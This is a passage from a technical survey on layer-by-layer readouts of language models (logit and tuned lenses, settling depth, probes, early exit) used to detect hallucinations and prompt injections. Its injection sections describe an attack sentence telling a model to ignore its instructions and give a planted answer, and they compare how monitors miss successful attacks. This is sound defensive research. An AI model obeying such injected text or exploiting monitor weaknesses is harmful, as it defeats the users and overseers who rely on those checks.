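Both lenses can be misleading. The logit lens may miss an answer that the model already encodes in coordinates the unembedding matrix can't read, so the prediction appears to settle later than it does. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output from each layer, so it may produce the answer before the model has computed it. Neither lens shows which information the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit lens as correlational, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns that information the model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

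An operator who wanted to set an alarm on settling depth would have to fix the lens first and recalibrate whenever it changed.

### Late settling as a sign of difficulty

The idea comes from image recognition. In 2021 Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur defined the "prediction depth" of an image as the number of layers after which a network's classification of it stops changing. They provisionally classified the image at each layer by comparing its activations with those of its nearest neighbours. The network tended to learn images with a high prediction depth late in training.

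Belrose and colleagues applied prediction depth to language models using their tuned lens. Across 143 evenly spaced training checkpoints of Pythia 12B, they recorded the step after which the model's top answer to each multiple-choice question never changed. They compared this step with the question's prediction depth in the finished model. The rank correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was lower on eight of the tasks and negative on two.

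This is decent evidence that predictions settle later on harder inputs, at least when measured with a tuned lens. Early-exit methods, which stop the forward pass once a prediction looks final, rely on the same pattern. But difficulty is only loosely related to error, since a capable model gets many hard questions right.

A late change can also make a prediction worse. Belrose and colleagues gave three older models a few worked examples with wrong labels and then a new question. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate layer and fell to chance by the last layer. Settling depth uses the final answer as its reference point, so it can't distinguish a late correction from a late mistake.

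### Detecting injected instructions

A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in a model's input to make it ignore its real instructions. Belrose and colleagues tested whether such text detectably changes the model's predictions across all layers, which contain more information than the settling depth alone. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added sentence telling the model to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they used the lens to read the log-probability of each answer option at every layer and combined these values into one vector.

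The detectors were fitted on clean prompts only, so they need no examples of attacks, which helps when attackers keep changing their methods. One of them, the local outlier factor, flags points that are much more isolated than their neighbours. The baseline was the distance between a prompt's hidden state at the middle layer and the hidden states of normal prompts. The figures are AUROCs.

| Task | Tuned lens, all layers | Logit lens, all layers | Hidden state, middle layer only |
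|---|---|---|---|
| Five classification tasks | 1.00 on each | 0.61 to 1.00 | 1.00 on each |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| MC-TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Near-perfect scores on five classification tasks made the experiment well known, but they are weaker evidence for using trajectories than they seem because, as the last column shows, a single middle layer did just as well on those tasks. The single layer also did better on two others, and the tuned-lens curve was clearly ahead only on ARC-Challenge. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since the single layer gives a detailed representation and the lens gives a coarse summary of many layers.

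Some of the weak scores may reflect attacks that failed. The injection cut Pythia's accuracy from 67% to zero on BoolQ, but only from 95.5% to 62.6% on SciQ. Every prompt containing the injected sentence counted as an attack, even when the sentence had no effect on the model's answer.

Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and added a tenth task, LogiQA. The trained lens below is their low-rank version, which was practical to train on the 70B model. The figures for the other five tasks are calculated from the averages they report.

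| Model | Lens | Five classification tasks | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Logit | 0.995 | 0.69 |
| GPT-2 Small | Trained | 0.997 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | Logit | 0.995 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | Trained | 0.997 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Logit | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trained | 0.997 | 0.78 |

The original result holds up on the five easy tasks, but the tuned lens no longer has an advantage on them. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that the large gap between the lenses was probably peculiar to Pythia. Detection remained weak on the knowledge tasks (ARC, SciQ and LogiQA) whichever lens they used. At 70B the trained lens did better than the logit lens on some of these tasks (0.80 against 0.68 on ARC-Easy), though each task had only 200 examples at that size.

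It's hard to attribute the strong results to the path, because Pettyjohn and colleagues included the model's final output distribution as the last point of every curve and didn't compare their detector with a single-layer baseline. The attack usually succeeded. In the median task, the 8B model chose the planted answer on 93% of the examples and the 70B model chose it on all of them. If a successful attack makes the final probabilities look unusual, a detector could find it from those probabilities alone. Rerunning the detector on only the last point would show whether the earlier layers improve detection.

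These curves are also limited in practice because they track a short list of answer options, and most requests to a deployed model don't come with one.

### What an injection signal measures

A monitor that detects an injected instruction may be poor at detecting whether the model obeyed it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They gave each model 2,000 prompts with an instruction hidden in outside content, such as a support ticket, and 1,000 benign prompts in the same format. Another language model judged that 800 of the attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

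They compared five signals:

- Attention Tracker measures how far attention at the end of the prompt has moved away from the user's instruction.
- The exposure probe is a linear probe trained to detect that an agent has just read an injection.
- Role Confusion measures how much the model represents the outside text as though it were a system instruction.
- J-Lens uses the Jacobian lens to look for attack-related words that the model is disposed to produce.
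- PIShield is a linear probe on the last prompt token at one layer, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.

Each AUROC below compares one group of attacks with the benign prompts.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
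| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey attribute this to blatant injections being easy for a model both to recognise and to refuse. On Gemma, J-Lens was barely better than chance at detecting successful attacks. PIShield still had the highest overall AUROC on Gemma, 0.935, because failed attacks made up most of the test set. An operator who compared only overall AUROC would choose a monitor that is weaker on successful attacks, which matter most.

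The comparison has a confound. To get enough successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey strengthened some failed ones by adding text that presented the hidden instruction as authoritative. These attacks make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so a detector may have responded partly to the added wording. On Qwen they make up only 53 of the 800, and the same split between the signals appears.

None of the five signals measures settling depth, the point where a prediction stops changing. J-Lens comes closest because it also reads words from intermediate layers, but it detects particular concepts. Belrose and colleagues' curves track the answer that the model is about to give, so they might detect successful attacks better than failed ones, as Attention Tracker does. Testing this would require computing the curves for attacks sorted by outcome.

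### The deep-thinking ratio

If late settling were a sign of error, responses with many late-settling tokens should be wrong more often. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, found the reverse. They start from the distance between each layer's logit-lens distribution and the final one, and take a token's settling depth c to be the first layer where the distance is at most g. A token counts as "deep-thinking" if it settles in the last part of the model, and the score for a response of T tokens is the share of such tokens:

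deep-thinking ratio = (number of tokens with c ≥ ⌈ρL⌉) / T

They set g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, and 0.85 × 36 = 30.6, so a token counts if its predicted distribution first comes within 0.5 of the final one at layer 31 or later.

Chen and colleagues' rule doesn't require a prediction to stay settled, although they describe it as strict because it tracks the smallest distance reached so far. That smallest distance drops to g at the same layer where the distance itself first does, even if the distance rises again afterward. In the Australian example, the rule gives a depth of 3 and misses the detour through "Sydney", which is the kind of event a hallucination monitor should catch.

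The tokens that settle late are mostly the ones a reader would expect. Words like "and" and "is" settle at shallow layers, while numbers after an equals sign settle deep in the model. In one response, the answer "13" settled late at its first appearance and earlier each time the model repeated it.

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families on three sets of competition mathematics problems and a set of graduate-level science questions, with 25 responses per question. The correlation between the ratio and accuracy was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and question set, and averaged 0.687. The best measure of the model's confidence in its output averaged 0.605, and preferring shorter responses gave 0.594.

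These correlations are weak evidence that the ratio would help a monitor, which has to judge one response at a time. Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups by ratio and correlated the ratio with the average accuracy of each group. If the groups' accuracies were 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64%, the correlation could be nearly perfect, but the ratio would still be almost useless for judging a single response.

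The selection method is a better test of practical value. It samples 48 responses per problem, keeps the half with the highest ratios and takes a majority vote. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort on AIME 2025, this scored 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half as many tokens. It matched or beat the full vote on the other three benchmarks too. Voting among the shortest responses did worse, so the ratio captures more than brevity. However, AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the two-point gain amounts to less than one problem. The method also needed only the first 50 tokens of responses that averaged about 6,400, which is odd because very little of the reasoning has happened by then. The ratio may reflect something about how good responses begin.

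The sign of the relationship can also change with the divergence measure and the reasoning effort. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of how two distributions differ, the correlation on AIME 2025 went from 0.869 to −0.698. The pattern also reversed when GPT-OSS-120B switched from low to high reasoning effort, which raised its accuracy but lowered its ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads the work over more tokens and so does less at each one, and they caution against comparing ratios across models or settings.

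Late settling can therefore accompany useful effort, a hard question or a mistake, and depth alone isn't enough to distinguish them. An alarm for late settling would interrupt some of the model's best reasoning, while one for early settling would go off at common words such as "and". *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion while studying which tokens matter to an answer. Late-settling tokens were too numerous to be informative by themselves, so the method combines them with a separate measure of relevance to the answer.

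### Hallucinated answers

A monitor could still learn the shape of the curve for a particular kind of error. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) examines facts that a model has learned but fails to recall. The researchers asked Llama-2-7B-chat for the same fact in several wordings and kept the facts that it got right in one wording and wrong in another. This is a live-generation benchmark, and because it compares answers about the same fact, a detector can't succeed just by recognising obscure topics.

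The correct answers typically emerged around layer 20 of 32 and stayed in place. The tuned lens showed the wrong answers before layer 20, in some cases from the first layer, but the logit lens showed them only in the last two layers. A rule that treated late answers as suspicious would therefore catch these errors with the logit lens and miss them with the tuned lens. Jiang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model produces a guess early without ever retrieving the fact, and that the guess takes a form the output matrix can decode only at the end.

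Later layers seem to overwrite a correct answer, as in the Sydney example, in only a minority of errors. At the most favourable layer for each type of fact, the correct token ranked first in about 31% of the cases the model went on to get wrong, compared with 78% of those it got right. In most failures, therefore, later layers had no correct answer to overwrite.

Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the curve of the output token's probability across layers, and it identified hallucinations with 88% success. But their definition of hallucination is broad. In a sample of about 200 errors, only around half named a wrong entity, and the rest were evasive or irrelevant. When asked for the field of the mathematician Isaac Barrow, the model wrote that it was "not clear from the provided biographical information". The curve for "not" may differ from the curve for "mathematics" simply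 because "not" is a common function word, whereas "mathematics" states a fact. A fairer test would include only errors that name a wrong entity.

A newer method, *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), uses the entropy of the logit lens distribution and ignores which token is in the lead. It applies the lens at every layer to the residual stream and to the outputs of the attention block and the feed-forward network, and keeps one entropy from each. It then trains a small neural network on these entropies, which number 84 for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Across three models and four question-answering datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. It scored higher than ICR Probe in all 12 combinations, by 12.1 points on average, and higher than the single-layer classifier SAPLMA in all but one.

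This is the strongest result for lens curves on hallucination, but it depends little on where predictions settle. A linear probe on the same entropies, which ignores layer order, also beat ICR Probe in every combination. Part of the gain came from reading the attention and feed-forward outputs separately, which improved on the residual stream alone in all 12 cases. The most informative depth also varied. It was in the early or middle layers on some datasets that supply a source text, and nearly at the last layer on TriviaQA, which tests recall. Yang and colleagues did not compare their probe with a probe on the concatenated hidden states, so the entropies may compactly summarize information that a plain combination of layers would also provide.

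One of the four datasets is HaluEval, where the label can nearly be determined from the wording of the answers alone. The proposed mechanism also depends on the test supplying the false answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty rises again at the depth where the model recalls the true answer while the text in front of it contains a false one. When a model writes its own mistake, the false answer doesn't come from outside text, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that the model often never recalls the true one.

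## The case for one well-chosen layer or a plain average

On the third view, most of this complexity is unnecessary. A detector that reads every layer will usually include one where the signal is easy to read, and a linear probe on that layer, or an average of a few such probes, may do just as well. Two general arguments support this view, one about subtraction and one about depth.

### What subtraction adds

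A linear probe on the concatenated activations of two layers can reproduce any linear probe on the difference between them. If the difference probe has weights w, the concatenation probe applies w to the later layer and −w to the earlier one. A difference probe can't reproduce every concatenation probe, because a concatenation probe can also give the two layers unrelated weights.

The same reasoning applies to a whole trajectory. Adding the updates to the embedding one at a time recovers every hidden state, and subtracting each hidden state from the next recovers every update. The embedding and all the updates together therefore support exactly the same linear classifiers as all the hidden states, while the updates alone support fewer.

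Differences may still be easier to learn from when training data are scarce, because of regularisation, which steers a probe towards simpler weights. Researchers usually train probes with an L2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. If a difference probe has weights w, its penalty is λ‖w‖². A concatenation probe needs both w and −w to produce the same output, so its penalty is 2λ‖w‖². It also has to learn from the examples that the two sets of weights should cancel, which is built into the difference probe.

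A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let d be the separation of a score: the gap between its averages on bad and good cases, divided by the standard deviation within each class. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves of the same width, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose a score from a later layer has a separation of 1.5, which gives an AUROC of 0.856. A score from an earlier layer has a separation of zero, but its noise has a correlation of 0.9 with the later layer's noise, perhaps because both reflect the topic. Subtracting the earlier score keeps the whole signal and shrinks the noise to √(2 − 1.8) ≈ 0.45. The separation becomes 3.4 and the AUROC 0.99. Averaging the two scores would lower the AUROC to 0.71.

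This example is the best case for Damirchi and colleagues' argument that updates remove fixed content. A concatenation probe with enough data would learn the same subtraction and gain as much. A plain average helps when the layers share the signal but hurts when they share only the noise, so it is not always a safe default.

### What depth adds

The second argument concerns information. Fix the model's weights and the tokens so far. In an ordinary transformer, each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer below, at the current and earlier positions, and from nothing else. Anyone who had the whole row of hidden states at one layer could run the remaining layers and obtain every row above it. (Kimi K3 is an exception, because its blocks also read the outputs of earlier blocks directly.)

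Information theory has a name for the consequence, the data processing inequality. If Y is the label and H(l) is the whole row at layer l, then

I(Y; H(l+1)) ≤ I(Y; H(l))

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By this measure no row beats the lowest one, since the tokens and their order determine everything that follows. Yet a linear probe on the embeddings would be a poor lie detector. What a good layer offers is accessibility. A multiplication problem determines its answer, but the answer is easier to read once someone has worked it out.

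This would explain why Damirchi and colleagues' LSTM lost its advantage when it read every token at only the middle layer. The activations at that layer determine those at every later layer, but a network with fewer than five million parameters can't reproduce the computation of half an eight-billion-parameter model.

The inequality doesn't apply to a single token position, because attention brings in information from other positions. The hidden state at the last token can therefore contain something at layer 20 that it lacked at layer 10. In a chat model, the last token of the prompt is often a fixed marker that opens the model's turn. Its embedding is the same for every prompt, so any information about the request that a probe finds there must have come through attention. Later layers can also lose information. *DRIFT* (2026) warns that the model has already projected its final-layer states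 towards the next token and may have discarded signals about its confidence.

A token's activations across all layers can therefore contain more information than its activation at any single layer. In the second zigzag example, the state (1,2) led to (2,2) on good answers and to (2,−2) on bad ones, which is possible only if attention adds information from other tokens. Experiments are therefore needed to show how much the other layers add to the best one for a monitor that reads one token.

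### A well-tuned single layer

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured this for hallucination in three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). The three datasets were TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, which contain dialogue replies. The benchmarks were teacher-forced, and the probes read the hidden state at the last token.

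Their single-layer probe is a logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty. Their multi-layer method, LayerMix, works as follows:

1. Train a probe at every layer and score it by cross-validation within the training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest scores.
3. Retrain a probe on each of the five and average their predicted probabilities.

The selected layers are usually consecutive, such as layers 17 to 21 for Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA. The figures below are AUROCs averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

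| Detector | Layers read | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LayerMix | Five | 0.954 |
| Best single layer | One | 0.952 |
| Average of the probes at every layer | All | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | One | 0.941 |
| CLAP, which learns how much attention to give each layer | Several | 0.928 |
| Last layer | One | 0.918 |
| ICR Probe | All | 0.578 |

LayerMix beat the best single layer by only 0.002, but it has a practical advantage because Lee and colleagues picked that single layer after seeing its results. Using three, seven or ten layers changed the average by at most 0.002. Across 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, LayerMix matched or beat the best single layer in 72 of 75 tests.

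The shortfall from averaging over all layers came almost entirely from TruthfulQA, where the average scored 0.916 and the best layer scored 0.940. On FaithDial, the average did slightly better than the best layer, 0.958 against 0.954. Including weak layers evidently lowered the score on TruthfulQA but not on FaithDial.

Using a nonlinear probe within a layer did not help either. A small neural network on the best layer scored within 0.002 of the linear probe in all nine combinations. So a curved boundary at one layer gives no large gain on these datasets, though comparing layers could still help, as in the second zigzag example.

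The results for the competing methods are much less reliable. ICR Probe did far better in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, where it averaged its scores over the whole answer. Lee and colleagues evaluated every method on the same stored hidden states, taken at the last token, so ICR Probe ran well outside its intended setting. They acknowledge this problem for both ICR Probe and CLAP, and say they do not dispute the published results for either method. They also trained CLAP with three-fold cross-validation and the other methods with five-fold, so CLAP had fewer training examples.

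Two of their other comparisons look directly relevant to trajectories. A linear probe on the differences between adjacent layers scored 0.810. A probe on the concatenated activations of three layers, at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth, scored 0.870, while single-layer probes at those depths scored 0.910, 0.941 and 0.934. The concatenation probe could have matched any of these by setting its weights on the other two layers to zero, so its low score must come from how they fitted it, perhaps with a penalty that suited one layer but not three. The same problem may have affected the probe on differences, so its score is poor evidence that differences between layers contain less information.

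### The removal test

Lee and colleagues calculated the difference between the average hidden state of hallucinated answers and that of factual ones, δ = μ₁ − μ₀. When they removed this direction from every hidden state, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.499. They used an unpenalised probe for this test, which explains the lower starting AUROC. They conclude that the signal is mostly a single shift in the mean.

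The collapse is less informative than it sounds, because the removal almost guarantees it. The two averages differ only along δ, so once that direction is gone they are equal. Any linear probe then gives both classes the same average score:

w · μ₁ + b = w · μ₀ + b

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that when the class averages are equal, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than one that ignores its input. This holds for all convex losses, including the logistic loss that most probes use, even if δ accounts for a small part of what a good linear probe uses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear predictor may still recover the concept, and that a linear score can still have an AUROC other than 0.5 because AUROC measures ranking, not loss.

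Projecting the hidden states onto δ alone is a better test, and it gave an AUROC of 0.834. That is well above chance but also well below the 0.952 of the full linear probe. Part of the reason is noise. If δ shares noise with another direction, a probe can improve by subtracting that direction, even one where the class averages are the same. The classical solution, Fisher's linear discriminant, uses the weights

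w = Σ⁻¹δ

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the hidden state's numbers vary together within a class. For a state with 4,096 numbers, Σ has more than eight million distinct entries, far too many to estimate well from several thousand examples. A version that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix reached 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between 0.834 and 0.952.

The evidence therefore supports a linear boundary in one layer, which is enough for the sceptical view, but it doesn't show that the difference between the averages is a good detector by itself.

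### Where the result stops

The main limit is that the models didn't write the answers. In a pilot, Lee and colleagues labelled 817 TruthfulQA answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote, 370 of them as hallucinated. Scoring these answers with the δ learned from prepared answers gave an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The δ computed from the model's own answers was almost at right angles to the original one, with a cosine of −0.095.

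This severe failure of transfer means that an operator can't train a probe on prepared answers and expect 0.95 in use. It doesn't show how well single-layer probes can work on live generation, because testing that would require training a new probe on answers the model wrote.

Transfer between datasets was also poor. Even after Lee and colleagues adapted a Mistral-7B probe with 500 examples from the new dataset, its average AUROC was only 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained on that dataset. The δ directions from different datasets had an average cosine of about 0.12, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA split by question category. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that different kinds of hallucination have different directions, though the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a writing style.

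They checked one obvious shortcut, answer length, which predicted the label with an AUROC of at most 0.61. But length is only one surface feature, and in *Reasoning Errors* a classifier given only the words of each answer nearly solved HaluEval. A small experiment on Qwen2.5-7B gives some reason to think the direction is more than an artefact. Shifting the model's layer-18 states along δ, away from hallucination, raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, and shifting them the other way lowered it. Accuracy varied by 5.8 points in total, and shifts along ten random directions had no consistent effect.

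### When averaging helps

Averaging works by cancelling noise, so it helps most when layers make different mistakes. Suppose K layers each give a score with separation d, and the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ. The average keeps the gap between the classes, while its noise variance falls from 1 to ρ + (1 − ρ)/K. The new separation is

d(K) = d / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With five layers and d = 1.5, the effect ranges from trivial to large:

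| Noise correlation | Separation after averaging | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One layer only | 1.50 | 0.856 |
| 0.9 | 1.56 | 0.866 |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 0.961 |

Adding more layers helps little when the layers are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, even an unlimited number of equally good layers would raise the AUROC only to 0.868.

LayerMix seems to be close to the high end. Solving the formula for the correlation gives about 0.97 for a rise from 0.952 to 0.954, or somewhat less if the other four layers are a little weaker than the best. A correlation that high is plausible for neighbouring hidden states, since each is the previous one plus a single update. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that combining four families of internal signal helped when they were complementary but not when they were redundant.

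### HalluTracer

*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies more on averaging. It argues that signals from different layers are weakly correlated, so a detector should average all of them. The method reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. At every layer, it takes the output of one attention head (128 numbers in most models) and applies a linear probe trained for that layer. It then averages the scores over all layers and passes the result to a logistic regression. Because it averages before any nonlinear step, the detector is a linear probe on the concatenated head outputs, with tightly restricted weights.

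Guo and colleagues tested it on six models, from Llama-2-7B to Qwen2.5-72B, and five benchmarks. In all 30 combinations, it had a higher AUROC than three detectors that each read a limited range of layers. On four of the benchmarks, it typically led the strongest competitor by about one point. On the fifth, a test of AI agents, the lead ranged from 5 to 23 points.

Some of those competitors were weak. One of them, a probe on the full hidden state, scored only 0.53 to 0.62 in five of the six models on TrueFalse, a set of simple true and false statements. Guo and colleagues averaged full-hidden-state probes across layers in five models and got 0.956 to 0.986 on the same dataset. Averaging probes that barely beat guessing is unlikely to produce such high scores, so the single-layer baseline was probably badly fitted. The average also beat the best single attention head in the model, which is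 a fairer comparison, by 1.0 to 1.6 points on HaluEval2, a set of factual questions, and by 2.4 to 8.4 points on HELM, a hallucination benchmark.

The claim that scores from different layers are weakly correlated holds for only part of their variation. In the three models for which Guo and colleagues broke down the scores on HaluEval2, all layers shared between 62% and 64% of the variation within each class. The remainder was weakly correlated, at 0.19 to 0.29 between adjacent layers and near zero between layers eight apart. Guo and colleagues also observe that the probe weights of adjacent layers are almost at right angles, with average cosines of 0.05 to 0.09, about what random directions in 128 dimensions would give. But two probes with perpendicular weights can still produce highly correlated scores if the same property of the prompt affects both.

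A correlation of 0.63 summarizes these figures reasonably well. At that correlation, averaging five layers in the example above would raise the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.897, and averaging 32 would raise it to 0.907. The part common to all the layers limits the gain, and the first few layers added to the average provide most of it. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged evenly spaced layers. Eight layers gave more than 80% of the improvement over one layer, and the remaining 20 or 24 usually added less than a point.

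Averaging probably helped more here than in LayerMix partly because a single attention head gives a noisier score than a full hidden state, so there was more noise to cancel. The layers were also spread across the depth of the model, whereas LayerMix tends to choose neighbouring layers.

### Do changes in the score add anything?

The same study tested whether the rise and fall of the probe's score across layers improves on its average. The researchers added four measures of shape: slope, contrast between two ranges of depth, total movement, and range. These describe the probe's score, so they are cruder than full updates. The figures are AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

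| Dataset | Average only | Average and shape | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 0.839 | 0.838 | 0.515 |
| TrueFalse | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.780 |
| HELM | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.556 |

The shape measures added nothing, although the last column may understate how well they perform alone. Elsewhere, Guo and colleagues report that the slope's separation on TrueFalse is 83% of the average's. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the slope's AUROC would be near 0.95, which is hard to reconcile with 0.780 for all four shape measures together.

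They also calculated how much any linear weighting of the layer scores could improve on equal weights. This calculation covers every linear use of differences between the scores. On HaluEval2, the best possible weights increased the separation by 2 to 4% in three models, which is less than one point of AUROC. An operator would have to estimate those weights from limited data and would probably lose part of the gain.

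This is good evidence against elaborate ways of combining one score per layer. It is weaker evidence against a network that reads whole hidden states, because each layer's probe keeps only the part of the hidden state that lies along its own direction. The results on the agent benchmark are also less clear than those on the others. A classifier given every layer's score and every difference between neighbouring layers beat a five-number summary (the average plus the four shape measures) by about three points on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but lost by more than six on Qwen2.5-32B. The five-number summary's scores in the paper's ablation are nearly the same as HalluTracer's in the main results, so it's unclear how much of the large lead on that benchmark comes from the average alone.

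HalluTracer reads only the prompt, so it can estimate how likely the model is to hallucinate but can't detect a mistake that arises partway through an answer. Guo and colleagues recommend pairing it with a monitor that runs during generation.

### The best layer is unknown in advance

Supporters of trajectories can reply that a single layer is useful only to someone who knows which one to choose. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the best layer ranged from 12 to 18, depending on the model and dataset. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, found that the best layers in four models were 17, 14, 10 and 15. For self-harm content, the best layers were near the end of the model, and for deception they vary with the type of lie.

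A poorly chosen layer can substantially lower a probe's score. On TruthfulQA, a probe at a quarter of the model's depth scored 0.855, compared with 0.940 at the best layer. The middle layer was a much safer choice, scoring 0.924 on that dataset and 0.941 overall.

If the operator has labelled examples, cross-validation removes most of the guesswork in choosing a layer. Lee and colleagues scored every layer on 5,000 examples in about 30 seconds on one GPU, and this is done only once for each model and dataset. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, 2026) proposes choosing the layer from the geometry of the activations instead. The method finds the first substantial peak across layers in intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary. On question answering and summarisation, it consistently chose the best layer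 or one close to it.

Neither method guarantees that the chosen layer will stay the best when users ask different questions or the model fails in a new way. The objection is therefore a sound reason to read more than one layer, but not to model their order, because a plain average also protects against a bad choice. The average over all layers needed no selection and scored 0.944 in Lee and colleagues' tests, 0.008 below the best layer.

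An average would still miss failures that appear only as a disagreement between layers, and it would do badly where early layers add noise but no signal. Trajectory methods might also transfer better. The algebra doesn't rule this out, because two probes that can represent the same boundary may learn different ones from the same data. Damirchi and colleagues' LSTM transferred better than the best single-layer probe on Llama-3.1-8B, but not on the two Qwen models.

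## Whether depth is gradual refinement: early exit and iterative inference

A trajectory is most useful to a monitor if successive layers hold successive drafts of one answer, because the monitor can then look for the draft that went wrong. The iterative inference hypothesis holds that layers do work this way. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) traces the idea to research from 2017 and 2018 on residual networks, an older design with the same additive stream. In its simplest form, the hypothesis says that each update u lowers the model's prediction error:

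loss(h + u) ≈ loss(h) + u · ∇loss(h)

Here ∇loss(h) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so refinement requires the second term to be negative at nearly every layer.

If the gradual refinement hypothesis is right, intermediate predictions should improve steadily with depth. Skipping a layer or swapping it with its neighbour should do little harm, because each layer makes a similar small correction. Running some layers twice should help. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) proposes a weaker version, in which a hidden state only partly distinguishes its own final state from those of other texts, and the layers' updates sharpen the distinction. This version doesn't require the middle layers to contain a readable early prediction.

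Experiments on removing layers partly support the hypothesis. Many tasks can do without some layers, but the layers are not interchangeable. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reviews earlier work in which models tolerated skipped and swapped layers except near the two ends. Removing half of one model's layers had little effect on its performance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but hurt its performance in mathematics. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that shallow layers matter most for retrieval, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning.

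### How early exit works

An early-exit method has to judge the trajectory while the model is still running. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, described the procedure for a model that generates text:

1. After each layer, compute a confidence score c between 0 and 1.
2. If c is at least a threshold λ, output that layer's top token and skip the remaining layers. Otherwise, run the next layer.
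3. Fill in the hidden states that the skipped layers would have produced, because later tokens may need to attend to them.

They tested three confidence scores. The first is the gap between the two highest token probabilities. The second is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the last two layers computed, which is itself a trajectory measure. The third is the output of a linear classifier trained to predict whether stopping now would give the same token as the full model.

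For the third step, the researchers copy the state from the exit layer into every layer above it. Each skipped layer then applies its own weights to the copy to produce keys and values, the vectors that attention uses. When they copied the keys and values directly instead, the quality of news summaries fell from 38.2 to 23.0 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary.

One experiment measured how much computation a perfect confidence score could save by stopping each token at the first layer whose top choice matched the final layer's. The model needed an average of 1.53 of its 8 layers per token, with almost no loss of quality. However, this model had been trained to make predictions at every layer, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models.

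In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) examined an ordinary model, the first Llama 7B, as it completed one short Python function. On average, a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect exit rule would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The word "range" became the top prediction at layer 7, lost that position between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. The word "for" at the start of a loop, which a programmer could easily predict, needed all 32 layers. Their remedy was to train the model to predict earlier, draft several tokens with the lower layers, and use the upper layers to check the drafts together. This made generation up to 2.16 times faster.

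These experiments show that many tokens settle before the last layer. They don't show that late settling signals an error, because they judge success by the model's own final output. A token that is wrong from layer 2 onwards therefore counts as an ideal early exit. A confident prediction can also be wrong. In the invented example about the capital of Australia, a rule that required a gap of 0.8 between the top two tokens would stop at layer 1 and print "the". If exits were allowed only from layer 3, it would stop at layer 4 and print "Sydney".

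### Gradual or sudden

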